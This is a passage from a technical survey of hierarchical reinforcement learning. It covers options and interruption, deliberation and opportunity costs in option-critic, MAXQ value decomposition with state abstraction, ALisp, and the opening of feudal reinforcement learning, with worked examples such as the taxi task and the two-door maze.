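Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which the agent had to finish as quickly as possible. In one, the agent crossed a two-dimensional space in steps of length 0.01. It had seven options, each of which took it straight towards a particular landmark and could start only within a certain distance of that landmark. One landmark was at the goal. When the agent ran every option to its end, it travelled from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, it turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and took 474 steps. The best route using primitive actions took 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps.

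The other task was to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at 1. Another brought it to rest at 2, but could start only when the mass was past 0.5. Without interruption, the mass had to slow almost to a stop at 1 and then accelerate again, and the whole task took over 200 steps. With interruption, the agent could switch to the second option while the mass was still moving, and the task took 121 steps.

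Neither task, as described, includes chance events. The agent reconsidered because its options ended in inconvenient places. It didn't need to stop at 1 or touch each landmark, but the designers had defined the options to end there.

### Reselecting at every step

In the limiting case, the agent reselects at every step and takes the option with the highest value, a mode of execution that MAXQ also allows. Sutton and colleagues point out that options are still useful here, because the agent compares them by their values $Q^*_O$, and longer options can make those values much quicker to compute than the values of primitive actions. In the landmark task, the agent would plan as if it were going to visit landmarks, then use them only to decide which direction to move.

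This case is awkward for a definition of levels based on commitment. One agent could keep its landmark until another becomes better, while a second agent picks the best landmark afresh at every step. The two agents have the same options and values and, apart from ties, take the same path. Yet the first agent's decisions seem to bind it for many steps and the second agent's for only one, so the definition would give the first agent two levels and the second only one.

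### Separating termination from interruption

The two agents use the same condition for when a trip to a landmark is complete, but differ in when they may decide again. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define a separate function for each. Termination, written $\beta$, ends a task and the accumulation of its reward. Interruption, written $\hat\beta$, lets a higher level decide again. The task's reward keeps accumulating through interruptions, much as a taxi meter runs until the passenger arrives, even if the passenger changes the route.

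Their formalism uses two trees. Each node of the task tree is a task with four components: the subtasks it may call, its termination function, the reward it collects at each step and a final reward it receives on ending. The final reward distinguishes options from goal-reaching methods. An option's final reward can be the value of the state in which it returns control to the level above, so that its policy takes account of the whole agent's later rewards. If a subgoal's final reward is zero, as it can be, what happens after the subgoal ends has no effect on its policy.

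The execution tree has a matching node for each task, with a policy for choosing subtasks and an interruption function. One base time step then has four stages:

1. The node that holds the right to decide picks a subtask, which picks a subtask of its own, and so on down to a primitive action.
2. The environment changes state, and every active task collects its own reward.
3. The termination functions determine which tasks end. If a task ends, everything below it ends too.
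4. The interruption functions determine which node will decide at the next step.

Each value in this system needs two task labels because the task whose reward is being estimated can differ from the task that makes the next choice. Liu and Jing write $V_e(s, \tau_i \mid \tau_h)$ for the reward that task $\tau_h$ can expect when the agent is in state $s$, task $\tau_i$ is about to make the next choice, and the agent follows execution tree $e$.

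Setting $\hat\beta = \beta$ gives semi-Markov execution, in which every subtask runs until it terminates. Setting $\hat\beta = 1$ everywhere gives Markov execution, in which the agent chooses again from the root of the task tree at every step. A designer can switch between the two without changing the tree.

### Two ways to lose by committing

Liu and Jing distinguish execution loss, which comes from using a policy with too little reconsideration, from policy loss, which comes from having trained the policy for an agent that would not reconsider. They illustrate both with a small grid in which a one-cell-wide corridor runs around a rectangular block. The agent starts near the bottom right corner and must reach the top left corner, with a penalty of 1 per step. At the top level it chooses a subgoal exactly five cells away, so it always has two choices, one in each direction. The lower level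 walks to the subgoal by the shortest path.

Going left takes 12 steps and going right takes 14, unless the agent is carried part of the way. It has a 50% chance of being carried two cells further along its route when it reaches the bottom left corner, and a 50% chance of being carried the whole length of the right-hand side when it reaches the bottom right corner.

If the agent must reach every subgoal, neither lucky jump helps. On the left, the jump carries it one cell past its subgoal, so it has to step back and then forward again, for a total of 12 steps. On the right, the jump carries it four cells past a subgoal halfway up the side, and walking back cancels the gain. Going left is therefore the better plan.

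If the agent can choose a new subgoal at every step, the lucky jump on the left saves two steps, which lowers the average to 11. The right-hand route improves much more. The agent reaches the corner in one step, and if the jump fails, it steps out and back in to try again. Each retry takes two steps, and the agent needs one on average. Five more steps along the top bring the expected total to $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$.

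| Top-level policy | Every subgoal reached | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best if the agent must reach every subgoal (go left) | −12 | −11 |
| Best if the agent can choose at every step (go right) | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1, the difference between −12 and −11, and the policy loss is 3, the difference between −11 and −8. The −14 shows that a policy trained for constant reconsideration can do worse than the ordinary one if the agent then has to keep its commitments.

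The example also suggests that commitment is not a fixed property of a decision. The first choice, left or right, determines the route, and Michon would have called it strategic. Which route is better depends on how often the agent may revise that choice. When the agent steps out of the corner and back in, it selects a subgoal up the right-hand side and then one on the bottom row, but reaches neither. Selecting a subgoal is formally a higher-level decision, but here each selection affects only one step.

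### When constant reconsideration does harm

Liu and Jing prove that reselecting at every step is at least as good as any other execution rule under two conditions. First, the deciding task's policy must be optimal for the rule under which it was trained, with the policies below it held fixed. Second, the hierarchy must either have only two levels or restrict every lower task to subtasks that the deciding task could also choose, which they call task-subtree compatibility. If the two conditions do not both hold, another rule may do better.

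With compatibility, the top level can choose anything that a lower task might choose. The top-level policy can therefore match or beat any choice made below, so it loses nothing by taking the decision back. Without compatibility, a lower task may be doing something useful that the top level cannot select.

Liu and Jing give a counterexample with more than two levels, in which letting a higher level choose again lowers the value of the task. To illustrate with an invented case, a head office sends a van to the north or south of a city and wants it to arrive quickly, while a depot chooses the road and wants to minimize tolls. The depot chose the motorway at dawn, when it was free, but a toll has since come into force. If head office leaves its decision alone, the van stays on the motorway and reaches its customers in 20 minutes. If head office decides again, it can still choose only north or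 south. It chooses north again, but the depot then chooses a new road, and the van leaves at the next exit for a back road that takes 35 minutes.

This limits how far the result applies to strategic, tactical and operational control, which would need more than two levels. The guarantee would hold only if the strategic level could choose everything that the levels below it choose, down to the movements of the wheel, and then the agent would hardly need the other two levels.

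### What reconsidering gains in practice

Liu and Jing tested these ideas in the four rooms with option-critic, a method that learns its own options. They made the environment less predictable in two ways. In the slip version, a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The teleport version kept these slips, but a move could also take the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the random event had a probability of 1/3.

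| Random event | Number of options | Options run to their end | Same policies, new choice at every step | Policies trained for a new choice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Across all twelve combinations of event, probability and number of options, the average fell when the agent reconsidered at every step, and fell further when it had been trained for this. The size of these gains is less certain because the trained policies varied widely. With four options and slips, for instance, the average was 41.8 and the standard deviation was 35.1.

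The policies in the last column come from an agent that ran each option to its end while gathering experience, but calculated its top-level values as if it would choose again at every step. Agents that did choose again at every step from the start of training learned less well. Liu and Jing explain that committing to options early in training takes an agent to places it would seldom reach by single steps, and lets each option be trained on its own ending. So the best degree of commitment can differ between training and use, even for the same agent and task.

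Reconsidering helped most when the environment was unpredictable. In a simulation of a four-legged robot that was sometimes moved to a random place on its map, choosing a new subgoal at every step raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. In one run without reconsidering, the robot was displaced at step 10 and made no progress until step 23 because it was still pursuing a subgoal that no longer suited its position. In three control tasks without such displacements, the gains were two to three percentage points. A further test on a simulated running robot gave gains of 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, both small compared with the variation between runs.

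An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Learning to Interrupt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) gave an agent hand-written options for walking to hallways and let it learn which option to choose and when to stop it. In the ordinary four rooms, the best policy never stops an option early. When they blocked a random hallway for up to 20 steps at a time, the agent that could interrupt had shorter episodes after about 200 episodes of training.

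### Learning when to stop

The agents in these comparisons need a termination function from somewhere. Sutton and colleagues left this to the designer. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup made it learnable in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), which adjusts the options' policies and termination functions together to increase the total reward. The adjustment to termination depends on the advantage of the current option, $A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$, which is the value of carrying on minus the value of choosing afresh. If $\theta_\beta$ stands for the parameters of the termination function and $J$ for the expected return, the gradient is

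$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_\beta} = \gamma\, E\left[ -\frac{\partial \beta(s',o)}{\partial \theta_\beta}\, A(s',o) \right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached. The update makes stopping there less likely if the advantage is positive and more likely if it is negative. This is a gradual version of the theorem's interruption rule, since option-critic raises the probability of stopping a little each time instead of stopping the option outright.

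Without a correction, the method tends to shrink its options to single steps. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that the termination probability soon rose to 100% in Atari games, so every option lasted one step. The formula suggests that this happens because the current option's advantage is at most about zero. If the agent nearly always picks the best option, $V(s)$ is close to the highest option value in that state, and the current option's value can hardly exceed it. Almost nothing then lowers the termination probability, which rises whenever another option looks slightly better, even if only because of an estimation error.

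*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more basic reason. Options cannot improve on the best use of primitive actions, so maximizing reward alone gives an agent no reason in the long run to keep its options long.

### The price of deciding

Harb and colleagues made options last longer again by penalizing decisions. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that a sensible agent takes account of its limited time and computing power. They assume that choosing an option takes a lot of time and computation, while running one takes little. Each termination therefore incurs a deliberation cost $\eta$, so $A(s',o)$ in the gradient becomes $A(s',o) + \eta$. An alternative now has to beat the current option by more than $\eta$ before the agent becomes more likely to stop.

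Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this average is $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step and $0.19\eta$ for one that continues with probability 0.9.

In the maze game Amidar, agents trained with the cost kept the same option along whole corridors and ended it mainly at intersections, where they had a choice to make. Scores also rose. In the version of the method that counts only the immediate cost of each decision, a cost of $\eta = 0.02$ gave the best result in all four games that Harb and colleagues tested. The score rose from 2,625 without a cost to 20,100 in Hero, and from 395 to 430 in Breakout. Raising the cost to 0.03 lowered the score in every game.

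Suppose an agent is running an option, and at three successive steps switching to the best alternative would gain it 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The agent switches as soon as the gain exceeds the cost, so a higher cost can make the option last longer.

| Cost of deciding | Step 1 (gain 0.1) | Step 2 (gain 0.3) | Step 3 (gain 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch | | |
| 0.2 | Keep | Switch | |
| 0.5 | Keep | Keep | Switch |

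The task, the options and the gains are the same in every row, yet the decision lasts three times as long in the last row as in the first. The duration of a decision therefore depends on the deliberation cost. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply every reward by ten, the gains become 1, 3 and 6, and an agent with a deliberation cost of 0.5 switches at the first step, although the best flat policy has not changed. In the games Harb and colleagues used, the same cost lengthened options less when the rewards were larger.

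For the driver behind the lorry, overtaking gained 1.57. If making a fresh decision carries a penalty of 2, the driver will keep following. A more alert driver with the same car and preferences, but a penalty below 1.57, will pull out. If commitment determined the tier, tiredness could make a driver's decision more strategic, and a faster processor could make a robot's decisions more tactical.

A defender of commitment could accept this. A principled criterion may use any fact about the agent and its situation, including how much effort it takes to decide. That effort might even explain why practice matters, since a practised driver decides with less effort than a learner. But the effort can take any value, and durations change gradually with it, so the model gives no basis for choosing two levels of effort, or two durations, at which to divide decisions into three tiers.

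### Where the price comes from

Later researchers have looked for a less arbitrary cost. Leal, Melchiades and de Oliveira Ramos proposed one in 2025 that shrinks as an option gets longer, so it mainly discourages very short options. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, object that duration is a poor guide to whether an option is still worth following. They set the cost from what the agent would give up by leaving:

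$$C(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

Stopping the current option has a high cost if that option is clearly the best, and no cost if another option is as good or better. The agent cannot learn this cost simply by maximizing its return, because a cost can only reduce the return and the agent would learn to set it to zero. The designer therefore has to supply a separate objective for learning the cost.

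They compared the methods in the four rooms after 5,000 episodes of training:

| Method | Steps before an option ends | Changes of option per episode | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic, no cost | 1.46 | 7.41 | 26.56 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 2.33 | 5.15 | 30.23 |
| Cost that shrinks with duration | 27.28 | 1.02 | 68.67 |
| Opportunity cost | 2.99 | 4.95 | 19.11 |

The agents with the longest commitments took by far the longest routes. The new method did best with options that lasted about three steps. It also adapted faster in Pinball, a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal, agents using the new method reached it in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty and 15% for the duration-based penalty. These are averages over ten runs that varied a great deal, but the new method kept its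 lead over the next 240 episodes. When the goal moves, the old options lose value, so the new method's penalty for abandoning them falls without any adjustment by the designer.

The table also shows that "commitment" can mean either reconsidering rarely or keeping to the same option for a long time. These differ because an agent may end an option and then pick the same one again, so it changes option less often than it makes a decision. Without a cost, the agent changed option 7.41 times in 26.56 steps, and with the opportunity cost, it changed 4.95 times in 19.11 steps. Both agents therefore kept the same option for roughly three steps in a row, although the second was about twice as committed when measured by how often it reconsidered. The same ambiguity arises when a language-model agent persists with a subgoal, since it may be bound to the subgoal or may be choosing it again at every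 step.

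## MAXQ: levels as a hierarchy of subtasks

Call counts, durations and commitment all depend on the designer's choices. We can also tell levels apart by what each can ignore. A driver turning the wheel does not need to know why the passenger wants to go to the station, and a passenger choosing between two stations does not need to know where the car is within its lane. Dietterich (2000) makes this idea exact in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. His MAXQ method breaks an MDP into a hierarchy of smaller problems, and he proves when each problem can leave out part of the state.

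### Subtasks and the task graph

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits on one of four special squares (red, green, blue or yellow) and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place. The 25 taxi positions, five passenger positions (the four squares and the taxi itself) and four destinations give 500 states.

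An option, at least in its simplest form, comes with a policy. A MAXQ subtask only states a problem, and the agent learns the policy. Subtask $M_i$ has three parts:

- The termination predicate $T_i$ divides the states into active ones, in which the subtask can run, and terminal ones, in which it ends immediately.
- The set $A_i$ contains the actions that the subtask may use. Each is either a primitive action or another subtask.
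- The pseudo-reward $\tilde{R}_i(s')$ expresses how desirable each terminal state $s'$ is for this subtask. Designers typically give 0 to terminal states that meet the subtask's goal and a negative number to the others.

The pseudo-reward affects what the agent learns to do within the subtask. But as *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains, it does not contribute to the subtask's value, which includes only real reward.

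Dietterich divides the taxi problem into four subtasks. The task graph records which of them may call which:

| Subtask | Ends when | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The passenger has arrived | Get, Put |
| Get | The passenger is in the taxi | Navigate, Pickup |
| Put | The passenger is out of the taxi | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | The taxi is at square t | North, South, East, West |

Get and Put share Navigate, so the agent has to learn to drive only once. The graph may not contain a loop, so no subtask can call itself, even indirectly.

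Whether a subtask ends depends only on the state of the world. It cannot stop after five moves, for example, unless the designer adds a counter to the state. MAXQ levels are therefore not defined by duration.

### Running the graph

The agent keeps track of its current subtasks on a stack, as ordinary programming languages do:

1. The agent puts Root on the stack.
2. The policy of the most recent subtask selects a child, which goes on top of the stack. This repeats until the child is a primitive action.
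3. The agent performs the action, removes it from the stack and observes the new state.
4. If the new state is terminal for any subtask on the stack, the agent removes that subtask and everything it had called. If it is terminal for several, the one nearest to Root counts.
5. The agent continues from step 2 until the stack is empty.

The next action depends on the stack as well as on the state, just as with options it depends on which option is running. The flat policy is therefore again usually not Markov.

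### How a value divides among subtasks

Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP. Dietterich proves a similar result for every subtask $M_i$ in the graph. If the policies of all the subtasks below $M_i$ are fixed, calling a child $a$ in state $s$ leads to each end state $s'$ after $N$ steps with a fixed probability, $P_i^\pi(s',N \mid s,a)$. $M_i$ is therefore an SMDP whose actions are its children. The reward for each action is the child's own value, which is the reward the child collects before it ends.

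Let $V^\pi(i,s)$ be the reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ until subtask $i$ ends. If the subtask's policy calls child $a$ first, then

$$V^\pi(i,s) = V^\pi(a,s) + \sum_{s',N} P_i^\pi(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^N\, V^\pi(i,s')$$

The second term is the reward for finishing subtask $i$ once $a$ is done. Dietterich calls it the completion function, $C^\pi(i,s,a)$, and the value of calling $a$ within $i$ becomes

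$$Q^\pi(i,s,a) = V^\pi(a,s) + C^\pi(i,s,a)$$

The child's value $V^\pi(a,s)$ divides in the same way, and so on down to a primitive action, whose value is just its expected immediate reward. If we write Root as $a_0$, and it calls $a_1$, which calls $a_2$, and so on down to the primitive action $a_m$, the value of the whole task is the immediate reward of $a_m$ plus one completion value for each call:

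$$V^\pi(a_0,s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C^\pi(a_{j-1},s,a_j) + V^\pi(a_m,s)$$

Suppose the passenger is at red and wants to go to blue, and the taxi is one square south of red. The best plan takes one move to red, a pickup, seven moves to blue and a putdown. That is ten actions, so the state is worth $20 - 10 = 10$. There is no discounting in this problem. MAXQ stores the value in four pieces:

| Term | What it covers | Value |
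|---|---|---|
| V(North) | The move north | −1 |
| C(Navigate(red), North) | The rest of the drive to red | 0 |
| C(Get, Navigate(red)) | The rest of Get, which is the pickup | −1 |
| C(Root, Get) | Seven moves, the putdown and the payment of 20 | 12 |

Adding from the bottom of the hierarchy up gives values of $-1 + 0 = -1$ for Navigate, $-1 - 1 = -2$ for Get, and $-2 + 12 = 10$ for Root.

### Depth in the graph

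Call depth does not sort actions cleanly in this graph, just as it did not for nested options. Get calls Pickup directly but reaches North only through Navigate. Pickup is therefore at the same depth as Navigate, which covers the whole drive to the passenger, and one level above North, although Pickup and North are both primitive actions that last one step.

An action can have two depths in one graph. Dietterich also applies MAXQ to a task devised by Leslie Kaelbling, in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to a random goal using 12 landmarks. When the agent is far from the goal, Root calls a subtask for reaching the landmark nearest the goal. This calls a subtask for reaching an intermediate landmark, which calls North. When the agent is close to the goal, Root calls a different subtask that calls North directly, so North is two calls deep instead of three.

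### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

The agent can learn the completion functions from experience. When child $a$ ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps, the simplest version of the algorithm makes this adjustment:

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\,\gamma^N \max_{a'}\big[V(a',s') + C(i,s',a')\big]$$

This version has no pseudo-rewards. The full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two completion functions for each subtask. The agent uses the first, which includes the pseudo-reward, to choose actions within the subtask. It uses the second, which includes only real reward, to compute the subtask's value for its parent. All the levels can learn at the same time.

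Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy, given enough exploration and suitably shrinking step sizes. In such a policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask given its children's policies. What happens after the subtask ends affects its policy only if the designer has included it in the pseudo-reward. A recursively optimal policy may therefore earn less total reward than a hierarchically optimal one, which earns the most of any policy consistent with the hierarchy.

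A small maze shows how the two differ. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room, with a reward of −1 for each move. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is two moves from the far side of the upper door and six from the far side of the lower door. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room, and another takes it to the goal. The pseudo-reward for Exit is 0 at both doors.

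Suppose the robot is two moves from getting through the lower door and four from getting through the upper one. The policy for Exit takes the lower door because it is nearer, so the whole trip takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves. Going through the upper door would take $4 + 2 = 6$. The policy is recursively optimal, since each subtask is completed in as few moves as possible, but it is not hierarchically optimal. In Dietterich's everyday parallel, someone who needs both milk and film might do best to buy the milk at a more distant shop that also sells film.

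The designer can repair the loss by changing the pseudo-rewards from 0 to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, the true values of arriving there. Exit then compares −6 for the upper door with −8 for the lower door and takes the upper one. But to set these values, the designer must already know much of the solution. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin had proposed starting with guesses, solving all the subtasks, and replacing the guesses with the resulting values. Repeating this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, though it is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

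A designer's bad guesses can do unlimited harm. If a square beside the upper door has a huge penalty and the pseudo-rewards still force the robot through that door, the loss is as large as the penalty. Even a natural-looking termination predicate can fail. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts leaving the room as success, just as Exit does. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms forever.

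Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it makes subtasks context-free. The agent can learn once how to leave the room and reuse that policy wherever the goal is. But ignoring context can make the overall result worse. For example, a driver who thinks only about overtaking quickly may pass the lorry and miss an exit 300 metres ahead. To overtake well there, the driver needs information about the route, which Michon puts in the tier above.

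### Abstract machines and ALisp

Other researchers chose hierarchical optimality instead. In the hierarchies of abstract machines that Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, the programmer writes a set of controllers that can call one another. Each controller is a partial program with choice points, where the programmer lists several possibilities. The agent learns only which of these to choose.

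Parr's learning algorithm treats each combination of environment state and program state, including the call stack, as one state in a new, flat decision problem. Rewards that arrive long after a controller has finished can therefore influence the choices made inside it. Parr proved that the algorithm converges to a hierarchically optimal policy.

Dietterich rebuilt one of Parr's hierarchies in MAXQ to compare the two approaches. The agent has to navigate a maze of hallways and intersections full of obstacles. In Parr's version, the top controller picks a direction and calls a controller named Go, which always calls one controller to leave the intersection and another to cross the hallway. Those two choose between following a wall and backing away from it. Go is therefore a layer in the chain of calls where the agent makes no decisions.

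Parr's controller for backing away takes one step back and then five to the side, whatever happens. MAXQ cannot represent this because a subtask does not keep count of its steps. Dietterich also had to specify that crossing a hallway means reaching a *different* intersection. Otherwise the agent would learn to step back into the one it had just left, since that is the quickest way to end the subtask. Parr did not need to specify this because stepping back does not advance the overall task.

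ALisp, a programming language for partial programs that David Andre and Stuart Russell described in 2002, combines this approach with a divided value function. It has three parts where MAXQ has two:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

The first part is the reward for the chosen action or call, the second is the reward for completing the current subroutine, and the third is the reward after the subroutine exits. MAXQ has no equivalent of the third part. For the robot in the two-door maze, the parts are as follows:

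| Door | $Q_r$ (first move) | $Q_c$ (rest of Exit) | $Q_e$ (after Exit) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −1 | −1 | −6 | −8 |
| Upper | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |

Without useful pseudo-rewards, MAXQ compares only the first two columns, −2 against −4, and sends the robot to the lower door. The third column contains exactly the numbers a designer would have to supply as pseudo-rewards, but an ALisp agent learns them.

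Dietterich concluded that an agent generally cannot ignore parts of the state within subtasks if it is to learn a hierarchically optimal policy. If the goal moves, for example, the best door may change, so an agent that always picks the best door has to know where the goal is while it is still in the first room. ALisp eases this restriction because each of the three parts of its value function can leave out different variables. The reward for a single move, for instance, does not depend on the goal, even though the total reward does.

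### Five conditions for ignoring part of the state

Dividing the value function does not save memory by itself. Ordinary Q-learning stores one value for each of the six actions in each of the 500 states, or 3,000 in all. The MAXQ graph without any simplification needs 14,000, since it stores completion values for every subtask and Navigate needs a separate set for each of its four targets. The savings come from state abstraction, which means ignoring some of the variables that describe the state. Dietterich gives five conditions under which this is safe:

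1. **Max node irrelevance.** Some variables affect neither the rewards within a subtask nor the way its other variables change. The passenger's position and destination make no difference to Navigate, which cuts its completion values from 8,000 to 400.
2. **Leaf irrelevance.** The expected immediate reward of a primitive action does not depend on some variables. A move north always costs 1, so one number replaces 500. Pickup needs two numbers, one for a legal attempt and one for an illegal one.
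3. **Result distribution irrelevance.** Some variables do not affect where a subtask ends. Wherever the taxi starts, it is at the passenger's square when Get finishes. The completion value for Root after Get depends only on the passenger's starting square and destination, so 16 values replace 500.
4. **Termination.** Finishing a child always finishes the parent as well. When Put delivers the passenger, Root is complete, so the completion value is zero and the agent need not store it.
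5. **Shielding.** The agent can never reach a subtask in certain states because the subtask, or something on every path to it, has already ended there. Put cannot run when the passenger is outside the taxi, so it needs no values for those states.

Together these reduce the total to 632 values, about a fifth of what ordinary Q-learning needs:

| Stored values | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
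|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion of Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion of Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion of Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion of Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

MAXQ-Q still converges to a recursively optimal policy under these conditions, as Dietterich also showed in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

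The third condition depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the rest of the job is worth 12 once Get has finished. Without discounting, it is also worth 12 when Get starts, whether Get takes two steps or ten. If $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth 9.72 at the start if Get takes two steps and only 4.18 if Get takes ten, so the completion value for Root depends on how far away the taxi started. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietterich concluded that MAXQ is less effective when rewards are discounted.

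### Learning speed

Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a harder version of the taxi task. Moves went in the intended direction only 80% of the time, and with probability 0.3 the passenger changed destination just after setting off. With state abstraction, MAXQ-Q reached the best performance possible for a hierarchical policy after about 40,000 primitive actions. Ordinary Q-learning took about twice as long to reach the same performance. Without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q was slower than ordinary Q-learning, so in this task the hierarchy sped up learning only because its subtasks could ignore parts of the state.

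The results for all three tasks show that storing fewer values is not the only way to learn faster:

| Task | Values stored by ordinary Q-learning | Values stored by MAXQ with abstraction | Learning speed of MAXQ with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3,000 | 632 | About 2 times faster |
| Landmark grid | 40,000 | 6,171 | About 3 times faster |
| Hallway maze | Under 16,704 | 52,043 | About 10 times faster |

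In the hallway maze, the state contains almost nothing irrelevant, and MAXQ stores over three times as many values as ordinary Q-learning. It still learned fastest there, probably because the graph rules out many useless sequences of actions. The comparison is not clean, however, because the two methods explored the maze differently and Dietterich chose MAXQ's initial values carefully, since its performance was sensitive to them. Parr's hierarchy needed only 4,300 values for the same maze.

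### Leaving the hierarchy behind

In the taxi experiment, ordinary Q-learning eventually outperformed the hierarchical agent. When the passenger changes destination, the hierarchical agent is already executing Navigate toward the old one, and that subtask does not end until the taxi gets there. The Q-learning agent can change course at any step, so it can turn round immediately.

MAXQ can remove this disadvantage by choosing actions differently. At every step, the agent searches all the paths from Root down to a primitive action, adds up the stored values along each path, and performs the action at the end of the path with the highest total. It then discards that path and searches again. With only one level of subtasks, this is equivalent to the interruption method of Sutton and colleagues. Dietterich proves that, with correct values, the resulting policy is at least as good as the hierarchical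 policy from every state.

The MAXQ search avoids the problem in the delivery van example, where letting head office choose again did harm because the depot then switched to a slower road. The search compares whole chains of calls, so "north by the motorway" would be one of the candidates and the van would stay on the motorway. However, the proof assumes that the search ranks every path by real reward. If the subtasks have pseudo-rewards, the algorithm uses them to select a child at each node, and the same problem can occur.

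The agent cannot search this way from the start of training, because a parent subtask can learn what follows a child subtask only if the child sometimes runs to its end. Switching only after training gives bad results, because the agent has not learned accurate values for situations it seldom or never met while following the hierarchy. Dietterich therefore made the change gradually, while the agent was still exploring. At first the taxi agent could follow the hierarchy for up to 500 actions at a time, and Dietterich lowered the limit by 10 after each trial until it reached 1. Performance dipped during the change, because the agent was visiting states whose values it had not yet learned, and then rose to the true optimum. In the landmark grid, the same change shortened the average trip by about one move, leaving it about one move longer than the best possible.

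### Can a level be defined by what it ignores?

The taxi task gives this idea some support. In the example with a value of 10, the reward for moving north is constant. The completion value for Navigate depends on the taxi's position and its target, the one for Get depends on where the passenger is waiting, and the one for Root depends on the passenger's waiting location and destination. No single term depends on the whole state. This resembles Michon's division, in which a driver can plan a route without considering the car's position in its lane, and steer without considering the destination.

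But these differences do not put the levels in order. Navigate depends on the taxi's position but not on the passenger, while Root's completion value for Get depends on the passenger but not on the taxi's position, so neither set of variables contains the other. Counting the variables does not order the levels either, because Root's completion value after Put is always zero and depends on no variables, and the reward for a move, at the bottom of the graph, also depends on none. In the hallway maze, the graph has several levels even though there is almost nothing to ignore.

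What a level can ignore also depends on how the designer distributes the reward. Dietterich considers a taxi that receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel. Navigate should be able to ignore the fuel level, because none of its actions add fuel. However, the penalty arrives while Navigate is running, and the agent cannot predict it without knowing the fuel level, so every value in the graph has to include fuel as a variable. If the designer assigns the penalty to Root instead, Navigate can ignore fuel again, although the environment and the total reward are unchanged.

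The programmer supplies the graph, though Dietterich hopes that later methods will automate this work. The taxi task allows more than one graph. If we delete Get and Put and let Root call Navigate, Pickup and Putdown directly, the taxi can drive exactly as before. The example state is still worth 10, now calculated as $-1 + 0 + 11$, but the graph has one fewer level.

The top of the graph also need not contain a strategic decision. Root never has more than one subtask to choose from, because Get can run only while the passenger is outside the taxi and Put only while the passenger is inside. SAE International would call the choice of destination strategic, but the passenger makes that choice before the episode begins, and MAXQ represents it as a state variable.

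## Feudal reinforcement learning: levels as managers and workers

In feudal reinforcement learning, one level of the agent, the manager, sets a subgoal, and another, the worker, receives a reward for meeting it. The manager is like a passenger who names a destination and leaves the driving to someone else. "Manager" and "worker" are labels for two tables of learned values or two neural networks, usually inside one program. The labels suggest that levels can also be distinguished by which one can set goals for which, however long their decisions last.

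### A chain of command

The idea dates from 1992, when Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton presented *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, a manager controls only the level directly below it, and only the lowest level can act on the world. Each level in between is both a manager and a sub-manager. Execution goes as follows:

1. The top manager selects a task for the level below.
2. The task becomes part of the sub-manager's state, and the sub-manager uses it to select a task for the next level down. This continues until the lowest level selects a primitive action.
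3. Control returns to a manager only when the state changes at the manager's own level of detail. A manager that distinguishes only the four quarters of a maze does not choose again until the agent enters a different quarter.
4. The manager then rewards or punishes the sub-manager, depending on how it dealt with the task.

The command "east" starts as an arbitrary signal to the sub-manager, which learns by trial and error what behaviour earns a reward while that signal is on. A manager's decisions have no fixed length because it waits for a change of state. Dayan and Hinton needed a time-out for commands that a sub-manager cannot carry out, such as searching for the goal in a region that does not contain it.

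### Reward hiding and information hiding

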